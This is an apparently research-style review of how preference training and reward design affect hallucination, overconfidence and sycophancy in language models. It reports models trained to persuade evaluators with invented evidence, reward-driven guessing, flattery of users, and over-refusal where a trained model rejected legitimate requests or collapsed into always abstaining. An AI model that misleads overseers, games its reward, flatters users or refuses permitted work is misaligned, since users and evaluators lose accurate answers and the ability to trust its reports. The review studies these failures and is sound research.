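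More recent results show that the problem persists but do not settle its cause. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models after post-training. On TruthfulQA, the errors ranged from 30 to 47 per cent, and the paper's correction method reduced them to between 5 and 25 per cent. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to both instruction tuning and RLHF. It also cites a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the conversational format.

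### Reward models that favour stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread fairly widely before preference training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards.

To find out why, the researchers took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test in which one response in each pair is known to be better, and added a random confidence rating to each response. The reward models consistently gave the same response a higher score when its confidence rating was higher, even if it was the worse response in its pair. When the worse response had a high rating and the better one had a low rating, the models scored the worse response higher much more often than before.

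They then trained the reward model further to score good responses higher when they expressed high confidence, and bad responses higher when they expressed low confidence. Reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model gave better calibration than with the original, using the same kinds of prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model's calibration error was 6.44 points lower than after standard training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. This controlled intervention shows that the bias in the reward model caused at least some of the overconfidence.

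A second method left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *r̄*)(*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, *r̄* is a running average of such scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point below average loses another point if the model states full confidence, and gains a point if it states zero confidence. This also improved calibration. But neither method checks whether an answer is true, so a polished falsehood that scores above average would still get a higher reward if the model stated it confidently.

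These results concern numerical ratings, which few people ask for, and it is less certain that the same bias affects ordinary wording. If it does, it would remove the hedges from a model's wrong answers, producing hallucinations without making the model less accurate. Claude Opus 5 tended to state answers confidently when it was unsure of them, which would fit this explanation, but Anthropic's finding does not show which part of training caused this.

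*Epistemic Traps* (2026) offers a theory of how such a habit could persist. It assumes that a language model treats fluency and accuracy as a single quality, so that if fluent falsehoods succeed with probability θ, the model estimates that truthful answers succeed with probability 1 − θ. If the reward model actually scores both as successes 70 per cent of the time, a language model that mostly produces fluent falsehoods would estimate that truthful answers succeed only 30 per cent of the time, and so would not switch to them. This mechanism is possible, but the theory assumes that models confuse fluency with accuracy and does not show that real ones do.

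Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward encourages it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) used such a reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The confidence readers would take from its text was about as well calibrated as for GPT-4's text, although the model was much less factual. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

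### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes errors harder for people to detect. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The reward for answers came from either a reward model trained for the task or a general one trained on people's choices between chatbots. The reward for programs was based on passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code tend to write only a few simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program.

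| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The figures for wrong outputs cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not reflect a change in which tasks it failed. In one case, the trained model supported its answer with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

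The models also invented evidence before preference training, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Preference training can therefore increase hallucinations by making existing fabrications plausible. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

It is disputed whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the result may come from major bugs in the set-up. In the question-answering task, the reward models were not given the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The language model could still learn to be persuasive, but it had little opportunity to learn to be correct, because it was given only a shortened passage, which in about 88 per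 cent of training examples did not contain enough information to answer the question.

The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving full passages to both models. They also used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or its prompt as well as on the missing text. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents.

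The critics have shown that a fairly ordinary set-up can make a model more accurate, so the original percentages are a poor guide to RLHF in general. But the original experiment is still evidence of what can happen when the judge can't check the facts, which is a realistic condition for obscure questions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with new human judgements, among other checks, but new evaluators may be misled in the same way as the ones whose choices trained the reward model. People are also known to approve flawed answers that are long or assertive, or that agree with them.

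### Evidence that preference training reduces hallucination

On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 21 per cent for InstructGPT and 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

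Preference training also reduces copied misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although one of the smallest versions did slightly worse than GPT-3. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark, but it improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI had not checked the post-training data for the benchmark's questions, so some of that improvement may have come from training on them.

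*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found the opposite with other models, whose accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25 per cent. Most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The multiple-choice format may explain some of the conflict with the InstructGPT results, since InstructGPT wrote its own answers, but OpenAI's test of GPT-4 was also multiple-choice. Differences in the models and the preference data probably explain more.

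The effect of preference training probably also depends on which falsehoods evaluators can recognise. An evaluator may well know that it is a myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and mark it down, but has no easy way to tell whether a retired teacher was born on 3 May. Preference training could therefore reduce well-known falsehoods while encouraging confident guesses about obscure facts, and a single benchmark would miss one of these effects.

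### Too much optimisation or the wrong reward

On the over-optimisation curves, true reward rises before it falls. A model that hallucinates less after RLHF may not have reached the peak, so InstructGPT's improvement doesn't refute the theory. If a model hallucinates more after RLHF, the cause could be over-optimisation or a reward that favoured falsehoods from the first step of training. Researchers have to vary the amount of optimisation to tell these causes apart.

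| Study | Amount of optimisation | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Schulman and Hilton | Varied | Score from a larger reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | Varied | Score from a larger reward model |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Varied | GPT-4's preferences |
| *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* | Varied, up to three passes | Calibration |
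| OpenAI | Before and after | Calibration and accuracy |
| Leng and colleagues | Before and after | Stated confidence and accuracy |
| Wen, Zhong and colleagues | Before and after | Correctness and human approval |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Before and after | Invented information and truthfulness |
| *More RLHF, More Trust?* | Before and after | Truthfulness |

None of the studies that varied the amount of optimisation counted false answers, and those that measured correctness or truthfulness compared the model only before and after training. The one study that tracked calibration during RLHF found no decline. Much of the evidence usually cited for over-optimisation is therefore better evidence of a faulty reward. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to answers stating high confidence encourages overconfidence even in a short training run, although longer training may strengthen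 the effect.

Some researchers have tracked hallucination during reinforcement learning in which the reward was not a model of human approval. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) measured factual hallucination step by step and found that it could increase. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) links higher hallucination rates to rewards for correct final answers.

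Researchers could test this directly by saving checkpoints at increasing values of *d* during one RLHF run and asking each the same factual questions, with the option to abstain. If false answers became less common and then more common while the reward model's score kept rising, over-optimisation would be the likely cause. If they became more common from the start, the cause would be the preferences themselves. The questions would need to cover obscure facts as well as popular myths, since evaluators can penalise the myths much more reliably.

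## Rewards that make guessing pay

Over-optimisation depends on a flawed score, such as a reward model that overrates confident answers, but a score without such flaws can also encourage hallucination. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and never makes a marking error. A model that maximises this score will still name a date when someone asks for the retired teacher's birthday, because "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess might be right. Developers can limit over-optimisation by stopping training early or improving the reward model. Neither would help here, because guessing is the best policy for this score, so they would have to change the score.

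### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the chance that a model's best answer is right. Under right-or-wrong grading,

- expected score for answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
- expected score for abstaining = 0

Since *p* is never negative, guessing is never worse on average than abstaining, and it is better whenever the model has any chance of being right, even a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday.

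Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points. Answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is more than zero only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 per cent with a penalty of 3 and 90 per cent with a penalty of 9. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. Three-quarters of a point for "I don't know" has the same effect as a penalty of 3. C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970. It only helps a model that can estimate how likely it is to be right, because an overconfident model will answer too often whatever the penalty.

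### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, grades responses to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, a response that admits ignorance might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

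They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

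Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which a benchmark states its scoring rule in the prompt. To test the idea, they put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of early 2026, with and without a simple check against hallucination. In the check, the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. Each cell below shows the score without the check and then with it.

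| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For Grok 4, it cut right answers from 49 to 36 per 100 questions, but it also cut wrong answers from about 47 to 15.

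With a penalty of 1, the check was worthwhile for all four models whether or not the prompt stated the penalty. Stating the penalty also improved every model's score even without the check. Kalai and colleagues report that, with open rubrics, the check no longer lowers accuracy when errors carry no penalty. But for that condition they changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

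Smaller models seem to respond mainly to the wording of the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75 per cent, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have made the models abstain more, but their abstention rate fell by 0.8 points. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, the threshold made almost no difference. A high abstention rate on an open-rubric test is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the stated threshold.

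### Training on right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often uses the same scoring as these benchmarks. The training software samples several responses to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. When only right answers earn a reward, neither abstentions nor wrong answers can score above average, but reinforcing right answers presumably also makes the model more likely to answer in general rather than abstain.

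In Gao, Huang and colleagues' *KARL* (2026), this kind of training on trivia questions quickly drove abstention to zero in Llama 3.1 8B. Its false answers still fell from 55 to 44 per 100 questions, because it had rarely abstained before and now got many more questions right. Qwen2.5 7B had abstained on about a third of the questions before training, and its false answers rose from 45 to 63. The same reward can reduce or increase hallucination, depending on how much useful abstention it removes.

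The harm is clearer on questions that have no answer, since greater accuracy can't make up for it. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on problems that lacked a necessary fact. The training prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, but the reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Training cut refusal rates by more than 80 per cent in some cases. The drop was slightly smaller for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of unanswerable problems, where its refusal rate fell from 30 per cent to 8 per cent.

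Song and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing to answer them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85 per cent of the same test set, far more than before any of this training. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 85 per cent, compared with 90 per cent after the standard training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused only 4 per cent and learned to refuse reliably only when about 30 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable.

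The refusals extended to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99 per cent of a set of unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located, which Song and colleagues interpret as reasoning about the limits of its knowledge. But they didn't test any factual questions that had answers, so the model may have refused many of those as well. Their reward also does little to teach a model to admit ignorance. If *u* is the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and *q* is the chance of solving it if it isn't, refusing pays only when

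*u* > (1 − *u*)*q*

A model that is sure a question has an answer (*u* = 0) should therefore still guess, however little it knows.

### Invented tools

Rewards may not fully explain these failures. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer by calling tools, such as a clock or a weather service. They asked questions that needed a tool, such as the current time in Park Forest Village, but gave the models no tools. They counted it as a hallucination if a model made up a tool and its output. They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, with the same data and reward, but required only one to reason before acting.

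| Training | Invented a tool when it had none | Misused an irrelevant tool or invented a better one | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool use with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Both versions had the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain why one invented tools so much more often. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning step. But the reasoning version also learned the task much better, so the difference may be partly due to how much training had changed the model. Training on school mathematics, with no tools involved, also made the model invent tools more often.

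In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than ordinary versions of the same models. Consistent with the earlier finding on missing premises, the reasoning models typically noticed missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on anyway. Training models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by an average of 14.7 per cent and made the reasoning 44 per cent shorter.

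### Rewarding abstention

The obvious remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which should teach a model to answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Gao, Huang and colleagues compared this scoring with right-or-wrong rewards and with their own method, KARL. The table gives results per 100 trivia questions, and the last column is calculated from the others.

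| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 | −26.0 |
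| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | 2.1 |

The three-way reward greatly reduced the number of false answers, but it also reduced the number of correct ones, and in some runs Llama ended up abstaining on every question. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above average in such a group, so training reinforces it before the model has learned to answer better. Once every response is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

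KARL avoids this by training in two stages. In the first stage, half the questions use the right-or-wrong reward. Wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, so a group containing only these doesn't push the model towards abstaining. The other half of the questions, and all those in the second stage, use a rule that rewards abstention only when none of the sampled responses is right. If any is right, the rule penalises abstentions as heavily as errors, which trains a model to answer even when it is usually wrong. With eight samples per question, for example, abstaining would earn a higher reward on average than answering only if the chance of being right were below about 20 per cent. That may be why KARL leaves more false answers than the three-way reward. KARL is better for both models by the researchers' own measure of reliability, but with a penalty of 1 the three-way reward is better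 for Qwen.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why a model can get stuck abstaining. If *a* is its probability of answering, every push on that probability is multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *a* is 0.001. This applies to both the reward for answering and the KL penalty that should pull the model back towards its original behaviour. A model that faces mostly hard questions can learn to stop answering in general, and then neither the reward nor the penalty moves it back quickly.

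They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost points overall. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. The collapse didn't occur when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers chose the mixture to meet their theory's conditions, so the experiment shows that collapse is possible but doesn't establish that it is typical.

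The balance of rewards matters in less extreme cases too. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for refusing unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing. Adding a penalty of 1 for refusing answerable questions cut the share of them it refused from 36.2 to 20.4 per cent and raised the share it got right from 46.1 to 57.2 per cent. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0.3 took a small model from almost never abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions to always abstaining. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone failed because the model so rarely abstained that there was little to reinforce.

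A reward can also work well because training doesn't fully maximise it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. By the threshold rule, a model should abstain under this reward unless it is certain. Yet after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2 per cent of one set of factual questions and 27.5 per cent of a set of hard science questions. The paper's explanation is that keeping confident right answers changes the model's original behaviour least.

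Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence *c*, and developers apply a threshold to *c* only when they deploy it. The reward for the report is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward encourages honest confidence, but used alone it can also encourage deliberate errors. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 earns 1. The researchers therefore add a reward of more than 1 point for each right answer. By the end of their single run with the larger model, it answered 98 per cent of questions with 94 per cent accuracy.

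### Whether benchmark scores shape models

The rewards in these experiments directly change the model, whereas benchmark scores usually don't. Developers can train a model to be honest whatever the leaderboards reward. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have improved abstention in this way without any reform of the main benchmarks.

Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use scores to choose training data, algorithms and models, so they are less likely to keep a method that reduces errors but also lowers accuracy. The choice of score affects which model ranks highest. Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA and found that GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet rose from seventh to first, although every model scored below zero.

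This makes the selection argument plausible, but it doesn't show that developers reject useful methods because of accuracy scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Some evaluations already penalise errors, including AA-Omniscience and a net score that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. The recent fall in hallucination rates could therefore reflect better scoring, honesty training or both. The objection is weakest when a benchmark is also used as training data, as GSM8K was in Yin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, because the benchmark score is then the reward. For other benchmarks, the best evidence would be developers' records of which methods they tried, how each affected errors and accuracy, and which they kept.

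## Agreeing with the user at the expense of truth

Sycophancy can lead a model to give a false answer to a question it can answer correctly, whereas a reward for guessing matters most when the model doesn't know the answer. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked versions of Google's Flan-PaLM whether they agreed with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest version disagreed almost every time. When the prompt introduced the user as a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

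### When agreement becomes a hallucination

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It produces a hallucination when a model answers correctly if asked neutrally, but states a falsehood once the user has shown a view. For a question *x* and a false answer *f*, the size of the effect is

P(*f* | *x*, user favours *f*) − P(*f* | *x*)

The second term matters because a model that doesn't know the answer might have given *f* anyway. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a medical study with 1.2 million trials, includes two kinds of trial that differ on this point. In some, the model answers before it sees the user's false claim, and the researchers keep only the trials where this answer is right. In others, the claim comes with the question, and a wrong answer that matches the claim counts as sycophantic, although the model might have made some of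 these errors without the claim.

A model can flatter a user without saying anything false. Suppose a user says they really like a mathematical solution and asks for comments, and the model praises its clear layout but doesn't mention an error. If the praise is accurate, the reply is sycophantic and misleading but contains no hallucination. The model would be hallucinating if it also called the solution correct.

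Agreeing with an opinion is not a factual error if the question has no right answer. But a model that tells one user it favours lower taxes and another that it favours higher ones has given incompatible accounts of its own view, and at least one of them must be inaccurate.

It can also be reasonable to change an answer when someone objects. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time on some kind of question, and users challenge 10 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. After a challenge, the chance that its answer was right is

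(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 23 per cent

so it should reconsider, even if the user gave no argument. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance after a challenge is still 95 per cent, and it should normally keep its answer. It is harder to judge a model that gives way when a user cites a convincing paper that doesn't exist. If the model can't look the paper up, it has some reason to believe the user.

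A test that counts only how often a model gives in to the user would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones.

### Right answers abandoned under challenge

Most later work on sycophancy starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised for mistakes they hadn't made. Claude 1.3 did so on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants sometimes also replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even after stating high confidence in the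 original.

Accuracy also fell when users said they thought a wrong answer was right but were "really not sure". The largest fall was 27 per cent, in Llama 2, and GPT-4 was the most robust.

Sharma and colleagues' test with poems best fits the definition of a sycophantic hallucination. They chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then named the wrong poet when asking the assistants to analyse them. The assistants often repeated the false attribution without correcting it. For example, one discussed John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath, although it could name Donne when asked who wrote the poem.

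*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) put mathematical and medical questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then contradicted their answers with progressively stronger challenges. The mildest was a bare objection. Stronger ones added a claim of expertise, then an argument, then a fabricated citation. The paper reported sycophancy in 58.19 per cent of cases, but this figure includes changes in either direction between right and wrong answers. Changes from right to wrong, which the paper calls regressive, made up 14.66 per cent of the replies, and changes from wrong to right made up about 43.5 per cent. *FIGS* (2026), another sycophancy benchmark, criticises the combined figure for giving the same label to caving without evidence and accepting a valid correction.

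The 14.66 per cent is a share of all replies, including those to questions that the model first got wrong, so the chance that a model abandons a right answer is higher. If half the first answers had been right, for instance, the models would have abandoned about 29 per cent of their right answers.

The wording of the challenge can change the results greatly. Fanous and colleagues found more sycophancy on mathematics when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that at the two mildest strengths, only the early objections named an alternative answer. They wrote late objections that named one too, and tested small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the effect of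 timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

Some of what looks like deference to the user may be the model reusing an answer that appears in the prompt. Researchers could test this by naming the same wrong answer without saying that the user believes it. Small changes to the prompt can also change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection to the original question and reworded it slightly. On the same 36 questions, this raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B abandoned right answers by 19.0 percentage points and lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by 7.8.

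### False premises in medicine and mathematics

A user can also convey a false belief by assuming it in a request. Acetaminophen is the generic name of the drug in Tylenol, so a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol has no true answer. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests of this kind about 50 drugs. The models had already matched the brand and generic names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B resisted most often, but rejected only 21 requests.

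When Chen and colleagues added to the prompt that the model was allowed to refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests. When they also told it to recall the relevant facts first, it rejected 47 and correctly explained why, so it already had the knowledge it needed. Because permission to refuse made so much difference, the models may have been following a perceived instruction as well as agreeing with a belief.

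Training on 300 such requests, paired with clear refusals, also worked. Before training, GPT-4o-mini rejected 12 of 100 false requests about cancer drugs, which were not in the training examples. Afterwards it rejected all 100, 79 of them for the right reason. However, the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, which may be a considerable drawback. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance because the model explained its refusals, but a user with a valid question might disagree.

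*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) turned 501 competition mathematics problems into false statements and asked models to prove them. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is wrong. GPT-5 produced a purported proof of the false statement in 28.5 per cent of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1 per cent. These replies are hallucinations, because any argument for a false statement must contain an error.

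It is less clear how many of these errors are sycophantic. On problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5 tried to prove 20.8 per cent of the false statements when it could solve the original problem, but 47.2 per cent when it couldn't. Lack of ability therefore seems to account for many of the errors. Petrov and colleagues reply that even a small model, Qwen3-4B, disproved most of the false statements when asked. But asking a model to disprove a statement tells it that the statement is false, so a model that went along with every request would also pass this check. Asking whether the statement is true would be a fairer test of what the model can work out for itself.

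The 20.8 per cent figure is a better estimate of how often GPT-5 went along with a falsehood it could have detected, although solving a problem is not quite the same as recognising a false version of it. Newer models can solve many more competition problems, so they probably do this less often overall.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

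The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

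OpenAI's standard evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because users may like a model for flattering them.

The episode is good evidence that post-training changes can make a widely used model more sycophantic within a single update. It is weaker evidence about which change was responsible, because OpenAI introduced several together and has not reported the effect of each. It also provides little evidence about hallucination, because OpenAI describes emotional validation and bad encouragement but gives no measure of whether the model made more false statements.

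### What people's choices reward

User ratings could teach a model to agree only if people tend to prefer agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two responses. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression then used these comparisons to predict people's choices:

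P(people prefer *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if response *A* has more of the feature, −1 if *B* does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight of that feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

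A response can usually be both truthful and agreeable. Sharma and colleagues tested cases where it can't be, using prompts in which users stated 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won in 45 per cent of cases. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

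This was a severe test because a reward model had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, and the corrections had no such advantage. It shows that raters and reward models can prefer a very persuasive falsehood to a correction, but it doesn't measure how often such falsehoods occur in ordinary training.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked whether people prefer agreement when the user is wrong. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The responses came from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public website) and Community Alignment (choices by people in five countries).

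| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Difference (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

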